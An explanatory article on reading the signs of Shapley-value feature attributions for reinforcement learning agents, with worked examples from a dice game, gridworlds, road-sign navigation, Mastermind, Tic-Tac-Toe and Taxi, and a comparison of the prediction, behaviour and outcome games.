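# How to read positive and negative feature attributions of reinforcement learning policies

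## Action values and Shapley attributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It has produced programs that play games above human level and controllers for physical systems as complex as the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most of these agents are neural networks, and reading their weights explains almost nothing about why they output one action rather than another.

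A feature attribution method takes a single situation and gives each of its features, such as a speed or a coordinate, a positive or negative number. This number is the feature's share of some quantity, such as the reward the agent can expect. One large family of methods computes these shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. The signs are easy to misread because each number is a share of the difference between two estimates, one of which is an average that the agent's network never outputs.

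### States, policies and action values

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, which consists of features: $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward:

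$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ would have done there, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A greedy policy takes the available action with the highest action value.

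*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a dice game small enough to work through by hand. Each episode starts with a roll of two dice. At each step, the agent may re-roll either die, both or neither, and the episode then ends with probability one half. When it ends, the agent receives 1 if the dice total 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The state has two features, the numbers showing on the two dice. Since there is no discounting, the expected return is the probability of finishing on 10 or more.

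In the state (3,6), the first die shows a 3 and the second a 6. If the agent plays optimally after its next move, the action values are 0.67 for re-rolling the 3, 0.36 for re-rolling both dice, 0.33 for keeping both, and 0.22 for re-rolling the 6. A greedy policy therefore re-rolls the 3. Half the time, the new number is 4, 5 or 6, which brings the total to at least 10, and the agent can keep the dice until the episode ends and collect its reward. Otherwise the total falls short, and there is an even chance that the episode continues and the agent can try again from an equally good position. The value $x$ of re-rolling the 3 therefore satisfies $x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}x$, which gives $x = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$.

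In larger environments the agent has to learn action values from experience. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, starts from arbitrary estimates and after every step moves $Q(s,a)$ a fraction of the way toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. When a neural network represents the estimates, it takes the features as a list of numbers and outputs one value for each action.

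### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $F$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$, which gives every coalition $C \subseteq F$ a number $v(C)$, the amount its members achieve together. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total among the players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes his solution as a measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random.

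Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a vote by simple majority and 0 otherwise. The parties join one at a time in random order. The first can never pass the vote alone, the second always completes a majority, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as a party with 49.

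In general, a player's Shapley value is the change in $v$ when that player joins, averaged over all orders of joining. Many orders put the same set of players ahead of player $i$, and grouping those together gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. The players ahead of $i$ can be arranged in $|C|!$ ways and those behind in $(n-|C|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders in all. The small party changes the outcome only when it joins exactly one large party. This can happen in two ways, each with weight 1/6, so the sum is again 1/3.

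Four axioms single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the whole difference between everyone taking part and no one taking part, $\sum_{i} \phi_i(v) = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: in a weighted sum of two games, a player's value is the same weighted sum of the values in the separate games, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have equal values. If $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\})$ for all such $C$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
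- Nullity: a player who never changes anything has value zero. If $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C)$ for every $C$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.

Accounts differ on how many axioms the proof needs. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists the three that Shapley used in 1953, but its efficiency axiom is stronger than the one above. For any group of players who by themselves determine the worth of every coalition, it requires their values alone to add up to the total, which leaves zero for everyone else. With the weaker efficiency axiom, nullity must be a separate axiom, and *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists it as one. Beechey and colleagues remark that nullity follows from the other three axioms. This looks like a slip, because splitting the total equally among all players is efficient, linear and symmetric but gives a share to players who contribute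 nothing. The difference matters for attributions because nullity is the axiom that guarantees a zero for a feature that never changes the estimate.

Game theorists often assume superadditivity, which means that two separate groups never lose by merging. Beechey and colleagues do not make this assumption, and it does not hold for features in general, because learning a feature's value can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Contributions of either sign are therefore normal.

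### Supplying a value for "unknown"

To explain a network's output, the method treats the features as the players. The worth of the full set is the output $f(s)$, such as the action value $Q(s,a)$ for one action. The worth of the empty set is the baseline, which is the estimate when no feature is known. By the efficiency property, the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline.

Shapley values require a value for every subset of the features, but a policy network only accepts a complete list of $n$ numbers. Entering zero for an unknown speed doesn't help, because zero is itself a speed. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) starts from the same difficulty: a trained policy is undefined for partial inputs, so whoever builds the explanation has to define the characteristic function.

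The earliest work on explaining predictions trained a new model for every subset of features, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues add that, for agents, a policy trained on fewer features solves a different problem, its training may fail to converge, and it need not resemble what the original agent would do with less information. They also reject using a reserved placeholder value for "unknown", because an agent that never encountered the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as missing information.

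The two standard solutions average the trained network's outputs over many states without changing the network. For an agent, it is natural to average over the steady-state distribution $p^\pi(s)$, which is how often each state occurs while the agent follows its policy. Here $s_C$ denotes the known features of the state being explained, and $\bar{C}$ denotes the unknown ones.

The marginal characteristic function keeps the known features, copies the unknown ones from a randomly drawn state $s'$, and runs the network on the mixture:

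$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\, f(s_C, s'_{\bar{C}})$$

The conditional characteristic function draws only states that agree with $s$ on the known features, and runs the network on those states as they are:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, f(s')$$

Some authors call the marginal version off-manifold, because it mixes features from two states and can produce a combination that never occurs, and call the conditional version on-manifold. Both versions have the same baseline, the average of $f$ over the steady-state distribution. Their attributions agree in every state if the features are independent, but can differ if the features are correlated.

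Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional version, on the grounds that the conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the known features as an estimate of the network's full output. The error of any candidate function is the sum of the scatter of $f$ around its conditional average, which no candidate can reduce, and the squared distance between the candidate and that average, which is zero only when the two are equal. The best available guess at the network's output is a sensible meaning for "unknown", but there are others, and Beechey and colleagues allow that the choice may depend on the user.

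### The dice state (3,6) in full

With the conditional version, the calculation for (3,6) needs the value of every state in the game and the share of time the agent spends in it. Both follow from the rules, and the 36 states fall into four groups:

| Dice showing | Best action | State value | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 10 or more | Keep both | 1.00 | 36% |
| A 6 with a 1, 2 or 3 | Re-roll the low die | 0.67 | 14% |
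| A 5 with a 4 or lower | Re-roll the low die | 0.50 | 21% |
| Both 4 or lower | Re-roll both | 0.36 | 29% |

Beechey and colleagues write that the optimal policy re-rolls every 4. But their figures are consistent only with a policy that keeps a 4 paired with a 6, which is the better play because the pair already totals 10.

If neither die is known, the estimate is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, which is 0.66. If only the 3 on the first die is known, the average covers just the states with that 3. The agent spends 58.5% of its time in those states with a 4 or lower on the second die, 22% with a 5 and 19.5% with a 6, which gives an estimate of 0.45. If only the 6 on the second die is known, the first die shows 4 or more about 71% of the time. Those states have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0.67, so the estimate is 0.90. If both dice are known, the estimate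 is the state's value, 0.67.

Two features can become known in two orders. If the 3 comes first, it moves the estimate from 0.66 to 0.45, a change of −0.21, and the 6 then moves it from 0.45 to 0.67, a change of +0.22. If the 6 comes first, it adds 0.24 (from 0.66 to 0.90), and the 3 then takes away 0.23 (from 0.90 to 0.67). Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.21 - 0.23) = -0.22, \qquad \phi_{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.24 + 0.22) = +0.23$$

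The two attributions add up to +0.01, which is 0.67 minus the baseline of 0.66, as efficiency requires.

This example explains a state value. Action values work the same way, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula: put $Q(s',a)$ in place of $V(s')$ in the conditional average and hold the action $a$ fixed while the states vary. The fixed action makes a difference to the result. In (3,6) the state value and the action value of re-rolling the first die are the same number, 0.67. But re-rolling the first die is a poor move in many other states, so the baseline for that action is only 0.41, and the same arithmetic gives about −0.01 for the 3 and +0.27 for the 6. The 3 hardly counts, since the action throws it away. (What remains comes from the conditional version: states with a 3 on one die have a high number on the other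 slightly less often.)

Two features form four coalitions, while the 16 features of a 4×4 Minesweeper board form 65,536, which Beechey and colleagues consider the feasible limit of exact calculation. Larger problems require sampling feature orders and states, or training a second model to supply the characteristic function. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common form of this model, which takes the state with each unknown feature replaced by a value that could never occur and outputs the coalition's approximate worth.

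### Where the method came from

Shapley published the value in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, counts it among the central solution concepts of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. In a series of papers from 2009 to 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain the predictions of machine learning models, at first by retraining the model for each subset of features and later by sampling. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee released SHAP, a Python package that computes approximate Shapley values for any model, and researchers soon applied it to trained agents. Rizzo and colleagues applied Shapley values in 2019 to a policy that controls traffic signals, and Zhang and colleagues in 2020 and 2021 to value functions for emergency control of power grids. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues objected that such work treated the features as independent, because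 SHAP offered only marginal approximations. They also objected that no one had worked out what the Shapley values mean for an agent whose behaviour would change if it lost a feature. They proposed a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), which the 2025 paper extends with separate games for an agent's action probabilities, its actual return and estimates of that return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed a counterfactual variant. Researchers have since used the conditional characteristic function in methods with other aims. *ReShap* (2026), for example, adapts it from both SVERL papers for agents with many features and many actions.

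## What a plus or a minus says: comparison with a baseline

A feature's attribution for $Q(s,a)$ is positive if learning the feature's value raises the estimated return of action $a$, on average over the orders in which the features can become known, and negative if it lowers the estimate. The estimate starts at the baseline, which is the average value of $a$ over a chosen set of background states, and ends at $Q(s,a)$ once every feature is known. Attributions have the same unit as the return, so −0.5 means that learning the feature's value lowers the estimate by half a point of reward on average.

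The sign of the action value itself does not matter here. Suppose the agent loses a point at every step, and an action is worth −50 in the current state and −80 on average. The attributions then add up to +30, even though the action value is negative.

An attribution of $Q(s,a)$ compares one action's value across many states. Reading a plus as "good" and a minus as "bad" leaves out what the comparison is with. Reading them as "the agent wants this" and "the agent avoids this" is even less accurate, because those words describe a choice, and a greedy agent chooses by comparing several actions in one state.

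### A minus for the best action

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a tiny maze called Gridworld-A. It has four ordinary squares in two rows, with the goal squares north of the upper row. The agent starts in one of the two lower squares with equal probability. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10. The state has two features, the coordinates $x$ and $y$. North is the best action in every square, and an agent that always moves North spends a quarter of its time in each.

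| State | $x$ | $y$ | Value of North | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | +0.5 |

The baseline is the average of the four values, 8.5. In state 1, learning that $y = 1$ narrows the possibilities to the two lower squares, and the estimate falls from 8.5 to 8. If we learn $x$ first, the estimate stays at 8.5 because each column contains one 8 and one 9. Learning $y$ then lowers it to 8. The change is −0.5 in both orders, so the attribution of $y$ is −0.5.

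The minus is correct as a comparison, because state 1 is half a step further from the goal than the average square on the agent's route. But nothing is wrong with North in state 1, and the agent takes it every time. The minus is also not specific to North. If bumping into a wall costs a point and leaves the agent where it was, $y$ also gets −0.5 for the value of moving East, which is a wasted move. Beechey and colleagues add that the agent would collect 8 from state 1 whichever coordinates it could see, since it goes North regardless.

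### How the baseline can set the sign

If we add two more rows to the south of Gridworld-A and start the agent at the bottom, North is still the best action everywhere, and its value in state 1 is still 8. But the agent now passes through squares where North is worth 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the baseline is 7.5 and the attribution of $y$ in state 1 is +0.5. The sign has changed even though the state, the policy and the action value in that state are the same.

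The arithmetic is easiest to see when the action value is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature:

$$Q(s,a) = g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_2) + \cdots + g_n(s_n)$$

With the marginal characteristic function, an unknown feature contributes the average of its term over the background states. When the feature becomes known, its actual term replaces this average, and no other term moves. The change is therefore the same in every order:

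$$\phi_i = g_i(s_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(S_i)]$$

The conditional version gives the same result if the features are independent.

Take a delivery robot whose present battery charge is worth 6. Early in training, the robot often runs low, and over the states it visits the battery term averages 5. The attribution of the charge is 6 − 5 = +1. After more training, the robot recharges in good time, and the average over its states rises to 7. If someone explains the same state with the same value function but takes the background states from the better-trained robot, the attribution is 6 − 7 = −1. The charge is exactly as useful as before. (More training would normally change the value function too, and then a change of sign could come from either source.)

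A competent agent spends most of its time in good states, so its baseline is high and many adequate features get a minus. The same features get a plus for a poor agent because its baseline is low. Signs from two agents, or from two stages of one agent's training, are therefore comparable only if both explanations use the same background states.

### Whose states to average over

The baseline usually comes from the states the agent visits under its current policy. A plus then means "higher than usual for this agent". Nobody can read the steady-state distribution of these states off a trained network, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a sample of the states encountered while following the policy. The paper also covers two cases where this is difficult. While an agent is still learning, the sample soon goes out of date, and the explanations have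 to change along with the agent's behaviour. When interaction with the environment is limited, such a sample is hard to get, and the only data come from agents that acted differently from the one being explained.

Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Beechey and colleagues (2025) suggest learning the conditional steady-state distribution from such a buffer. This is convenient, but the buffer can also hold states from earlier versions of the policy. If half of the robot's buffer dates from its early period and half from its later one, the battery term averages 6, and the attribution of the charge is zero only because of how much old data the buffer retains.

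A third option is to use a single reference state. Unknown features take their values from the reference, and the attributions add up to the difference in value between the state being explained and the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. A feature that has the same value in both states always gets zero, however much the agent relies on it.

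Research on ordinary prediction models has mostly been wary of using a single reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Zero is an especially poor default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares two equivalent linear models of height, weight and gender. With all zeros as the reference, the two models get different attributions because zero means something different in each. With feature means as the reference, the attributions don't depend on how gender is coded. A robot's coordinates raise the same problem because someone has to choose the origin. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single reference only when an informative one exists. Some control tasks have one,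 such as a vehicle travelling at its target speed in the middle of its lane. A plus then means "better than on target", which is narrower than "better than usual" but perhaps easier to explain to an engineer.

I would not take reassurance about any of this from tests of how much background data an explanation needs.

 

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues explained the actions of agents in six simulated control tasks and found that a handful of background states was often enough. They drew all the background states for each task from ten episodes of the agent under study, so they did not test which agent's states to use.

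### Attributions that average to zero

Beechey and colleagues prove that when the background is the agent's own states, each feature's conditional attribution averages to exactly zero over the steady-state distribution. This holds for attributions of an estimated return and of an action's probability.

The proof is short. Let $f$ be the quantity explained, and let $v_s(C)$ be the worth of coalition $C$ in state $s$, which is the average of $f$ over the states that agree with $s$ on the features in $C$. Averaging this over all visited states gives

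$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}[v_s(C)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid S_C]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f(S)]$$

The result is the same for every coalition $C$, so the difference $v_s(C \cup \{i\}) - v_s(C)$ averages to zero. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, so it also averages to zero.

Beechey and colleagues say in their main text that the result follows from the efficiency axiom. Efficiency alone is not enough, because it only guarantees that the features' averages add up to zero. The proof in their appendix uses the step above, which shows that each average is zero.

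The marginal version has the same property if the background states and the states to explain come from the same distribution. Swapping the roles of the background state and the explained state then doesn't change the average over pairs of states, so a coalition has the same average value as the set of all the other features. The terms of the Shapley formula therefore cancel in pairs.

A bar chart of each feature's mean signed attribution is therefore useless as a summary of such explanations. In Gridworld-A, the bar for $y$ would have zero height, just like the bar for $x$. If a bar differs from zero, either the states in the chart differ from the background states or the estimates contain errors. A plot of attributions against the feature's own value would show that $y$'s attribution is −0.5 in the lower row and +0.5 in the upper row.

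All this assumes that $f$ stays the same from state to state. Charts that explain whichever action the agent chose break this assumption, since each action has its own baseline. For a greedy agent, the attributions in such a chart add up to zero or more on average, because picking the best action in each state gives an average value at least as high as always picking the same action. A positive average total therefore reflects how the agent selects actions, and would appear even if the agent's estimates were wrong.

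The common remedy is to average absolute values, which measures how far a feature typically moves the estimate but not in which direction. In Gridworld-A this gives 0.5 for $y$ and 0 for $x$, so $y$ ranks first although the agent needs neither coordinate to act well. *ReShap* shows bar charts of these averages for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent's bars are negligible because it took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so there was no difference from the baseline to divide among the features.

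Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether a feature's average absolute attribution indicates how much an agent's return depends on that feature. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. In the Swimmer task, returns fell most when they replaced the features with the largest attributions, and the correlation between average absolute attribution and the resulting return was −0.91. The correlation was −0.83 in a lunar landing task and between −0.53 and −0.69 in three others. It was −0.04 in Hopper, where a one-legged robot falls over easily, because replacing almost any feature ruined the return. The average absolute attribution is therefore some evidence of how much return depends on a feature, but poor evidence in tasks where a small error ends the episode.

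They also warn against reading a change of sign over time as a change in a feature's role. As the simulated swimmer moves, the torque on one joint and the attribution for the sideways velocity of the swimmer's tip both swing from strongly positive to strongly negative and back. Since the attributions add up to the torque minus its average, a feature that accounts for much of the torque has to swing with it. A minus here means that the velocity pushes the torque below its average, and the velocity matters as much as it did before the swing.

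### The re-roll pattern in the dice game

In the dice state (3,6), the optimal policy re-rolls the die with the negative attribution and keeps the other. Beechey and colleagues calculated the attributions of the state value in all 36 states and found the same match everywhere: a die has a negative attribution exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls it. The arithmetic used for (3,6) reproduces the pattern:

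| Dice | Lower die | Higher die | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 1 to 3, or two 4s | −0.15 | −0.15 | Re-roll both |
| 1, 2 or 3 with a 4 | −0.22 | −0.08 | Re-roll both |
| 1, 2 or 3 with a 5 | −0.25 | +0.09 | Re-roll the lower |
| 4 with a 5 | −0.17 | +0.01 | Re-roll the lower |
| 1, 2 or 3 with a 6 | −0.22 | +0.23 | Re-roll the lower |
| 4 with a 6 | +0.01 | +0.32 | Keep both |
| 5 with a 6 | +0.11 | +0.23 | Keep both |
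| Two 5s or two 6s | +0.17 | +0.17 | Keep both |

Beechey and colleagues suggest that an agent might use negative attributions to find features worth changing, but leave the idea to future work. The dice game suits this idea unusually well. A re-roll replaces a number with a random one, so re-rolling helps when the number is poor compared with what the dice usually show, and an attribution is based on a similar comparison. Even so, two of the matches are close, since the 5 next to a 4 and the 4 next to a 6 have attributions of only about +0.013 and +0.015.

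The pattern also depends on the baseline. With the single reference state (6,6), the 5 in state (1,5) gets an attribution of −0.08 instead of +0.09 because it is now compared with a 6, even though the optimal policy still keeps the 5.

The rule does not hold in general, as Gridworld-A shows. The best action there changes $y$ in all four states, so the rule would require a negative attribution for $y$ in each of them, but the attribution is +0.5 in states 3 and 4. The rule must fail whenever the best action changes a feature in every state the agent visits, because the feature's attributions would all have to be negative and could not average to zero, as the zero-average result requires. The dice game avoids this problem because the policy re-rolls each die in some states and keeps it in others. The rule also fails in the other direction, because a feature can have a negative attribution even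 when the agent cannot change it. For example, a headwind that lowers a drone's estimated return gets a negative attribution, although the drone cannot change the wind.

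## Signs for estimated value, action choice and actual return

A headwind lowers a drone's estimated return. It may also make the drone more likely to descend, and the drone may achieve a higher actual return with a wind sensor than without one. The wind then has a negative attribution for the estimated return but positive attributions for the choice to descend and the actual return. Beechey and colleagues (2025) call these three quantities prediction, behaviour and outcome, and define a separate Shapley game for each.

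### Three games with the same players

The players are always the features of the state $s$, and the Shapley formula stays the same. Only the characteristic function differs.

The prediction game divides an estimate $\hat V(s)$ of the return, which may come from the agent's own network or from an outside observer. It uses the conditional characteristic function from the dice game:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

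The behaviour game divides the probability of one action $a$ in the same way:

$$v_{\text{beh}}^{a}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

If the agent never acts at random, this average is the share of its time in the matching states that it spends taking $a$.

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for every coalition, so a feature's behaviour attributions add up to 0 across the actions. A positive attribution for one action therefore always comes with a negative one for some other action, which may not be the one a reader expects. In one example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent moves clockwise around four squares, two of them green. In the green square where it goes North, the colour has an attribution of +0.125 for North and also for West, because the agent goes West from the other green square. The colour's attributions for East and South are −0.125 each.

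The outcome game divides the return that the agent can expect from $s$. If the agent cannot see a feature, it may act differently, and the different action may change the return. The worth of a coalition $C$ takes four steps to calculate:

1. Take the behaviour game's probability of every action in $s$ when the agent knows only the features in $C$. If some actions are impossible in $s$, set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest.
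2. Let the agent draw its action from these probabilities whenever it is in $s$.
3. Let it follow its normal policy, with all features visible, in every other state.
4. Calculate the expected return from $s$ under this mixed policy.

In symbols:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu_C(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{beh}}^{a}(C) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

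The second step also applies when the agent comes back to $s$. Suppose a wrong move loses the agent a point and leaves it where it was, and that with the known features the agent picks the right move with probability one half. The agent then needs two tries on average, so the coalition is worth one point less than the full set of features.

Changing the policy in only one state isolates the agent's use of a feature in that state. So a fuel gauge that matters only at the last petrol station may get almost no outcome attribution on the road before it. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues also has a global version, which hides the features in every state and so includes later uses.

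| Game | Quantity divided | Baseline | Meaning of a plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Estimated return | Average estimate over the agent's states | Knowing the feature raises the estimate |
| Behaviour | Probability of one action | How often the agent takes that action overall | Knowing the feature makes the action more likely |
| Outcome | Expected return from this state | Return from this state if the agent sees no features there | The agent earns more because it can see the feature |

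Outcome attributions need not average to zero over the agent's experience, because the outcome baseline is not an average over states. If the policy is optimal, they add up to zero or more in every state, because acting on less information cannot yield a higher return than optimal play. A single feature can still have a negative attribution, as one coordinate does in a five-state gridworld discussed later. A negative total in any state means the policy is not optimal, because the agent would get a higher return from that state by ignoring all its features there.

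*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome game measures only how useful a feature is as information for decisions, so a feature can have a large effect on the environment and still get an attribution of zero. If the drone flies straight ahead in every state, the headwind's outcome attribution is zero even if the wind halves the return.

Rachum and colleagues also propose replacing the return with a behaviour measure, though they have not implemented this. A behaviour measure quantifies how strongly a policy shows some pattern. One example is the probability that a car fails to slow down when it is close to the vehicle ahead. With that measure, a positive attribution would mean that seeing the feature makes the car tailgate more, which is undesirable.

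### One road sign with three different signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three games with an autonomous vehicle that follows road signs across a city. The two features are the direction and distance shown on each sign. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, so the state is (R,10), and the vehicle turns right. The second points left and gives 2 miles, so the state is (L,2), and the vehicle turns left and arrives.

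Every turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode. The vehicle spends half its time in each state.

These are the coalition values in state (R,10):

| Known features | Probability of turning right | Return obtained | Predicted return |
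|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Attribution of direction** | **+0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

As in the dice game, we average over two orders. If the distance comes first, it already identifies the junction, so adding the direction changes nothing in any column. The direction's attribution is therefore half the change from the first row to the second, which is its contribution when it comes first.

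For behaviour, if no feature is known, the vehicle could be at either junction. It turns right at only one of them, so the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Learning the direction raises this probability to 1, so the attribution is ½(1 − 0.5) = +0.25.

A vehicle that sees neither feature turns left or right with equal probability. Both routes give a return of 8, so seeing the direction does not change the return, and the direction's attribution for actual return is 0.

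For prediction, the estimate without any features is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Learning that the arrow points right lowers it to 8, because the vehicle meets that arrow only at the junction further from the destination. The attribution is ½(8 − 8.5) = −0.25.

At the second junction, the direction's attributions are all positive, with +0.25 for the probability of turning left, +2.5 for the return obtained and +0.25 for the predicted return. The outcome attribution is much larger because a vehicle that sees neither feature gets a return of 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. Over the two junctions, the direction's outcome attribution averages 1.25 and its prediction attribution averages zero.

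The conditional version gives the distance the same attributions as the direction in both states, even if the vehicle steers only by the arrows. This is because either feature is enough to identify the junction. Beechey and colleagues also consider a vehicle that follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise chooses at random. For this vehicle, the direction gets +0.5 for the right turn at the first junction and the distance gets 0. The marginal version gives the same result for a policy that reads only the direction.

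### Opposite signs in Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many belong in the other place. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess. The features are the cells of the board, which show earlier guesses and their clues.

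The optimal policy that they explain starts with AA. From the rules, it can meet four boards:

| Board | Share of time | Next guess | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | AA | −1 |
| AA, with one letter in the right place | 25% | BA | −0.5 |
| AA, with no letter in the right place | 12.5% | BB | 0 |
| AA and BA, both wrong | 12.5% | AB | 0 |

On the empty board, the bottom-row cells, where the first guess will go, have large positive attributions for the choice of AA. The same cells have large negative attributions for the predicted return and zero attribution for the return obtained.

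An empty bottom row shows that the game has just begun. The agent always guesses AA then, so the probability of AA rises from an average of 0.5 to 1. It also expects to lose the most points at the start, so its value estimate falls from an average of −0.625 to −1. But every first guess is equally good, so the agent would do just as well choosing one without looking at the board.

Beechey and colleagues scaled the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, and they describe the behaviour and prediction attributions here as equal in magnitude. Before scaling, the totals are +0.5 for the probability and −0.375 points for the estimate.

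If one letter of AA is in the right place, the code is AB or BA, and the agent tries BA. The clue has a large positive attribution for this choice and for the return obtained because it narrows down the possible codes. It has a large negative attribution for the predicted return because a clue of 0 would have left only BB. If BA is also wrong, only AB remains. The cells for the guess BA and its clues then have high attributions in all three games, since the right guess can be worked out from them, as can the fact that the agent will lose no more points.

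*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* has a behaviour example from a larger version, with four-letter codes made from A, B and C. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess is CCCB. The cells for the last three guesses have the most influence on this choice, while those for AACA are neutral. The clue for AACA is the only one that rules out CCBC, so the paper is wrong to explain the neutral cells by saying that this guess has become redundant. The other clues show that the code has three Cs and a B in third or fourth place, which leaves CCBC and CCCB. AACA had one letter in the right place, and since the code contains no A, that letter must be the C in third place.

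The neutral attribution could still be correct, because the agent might guess CCCB next whatever the first clue was. Or the approximation might have missed the clue's influence, and the game is too large to check this exactly. A behaviour attribution describes what influences this agent's choice, which might differ from the information a good player would need.

### Zeros in Tic-Tac-Toe

Tic-Tac-Toe is the clearest example of a feature that matters to the agent but has a prediction attribution of zero. Beechey and colleagues had an optimal agent play against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, which is worth 0, so every board the agent meets has a state value of 0. The average for every coalition is therefore 0, and so is the prediction attribution of each of the nine squares.

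On the example board, the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent loses unless it blocks by marking the bottom-centre square. Those two marks have the highest outcome attributions. If the agent cannot see them, it sometimes plays as it would on other boards, fails to block, and loses the game and a point.

The zero attributions are for the state value. A move that leaves the line open has a value of −1 and blocking has a value of 0, so attributions for this agent's action values can be nonzero. Beechey and colleagues (2023) concede that a constant value function is uncommon. But they also compared the outcome and prediction games in every state of a randomly built gridworld with 80 states, and the two sets of attributions still differed persistently.

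### A minus for the destination in Taxi

In the Taxi task, the agent drives around a grid to collect a passenger and deliver them. The features are the taxi's coordinates $x$ and $y$, the passenger's location and the destination. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

In one state that Beechey and colleagues examine, the taxi drives south toward a waiting passenger. The passenger's location has the largest attribution for this choice, and it is positive. But the location's attribution for the predicted return is negative, because the taxi still has to collect the passenger.

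The destination has a small negative attribution for driving south. Beechey and colleagues suggest that when the policy is given the destination but not the passenger's location, the taxi is more likely to head for the destination, which is the wrong move at this stage. If so, the negative attribution would come from coalitions that leave out the passenger's location, and would not show that the destination makes the taxi less likely to drive south when the policy is given all four features.

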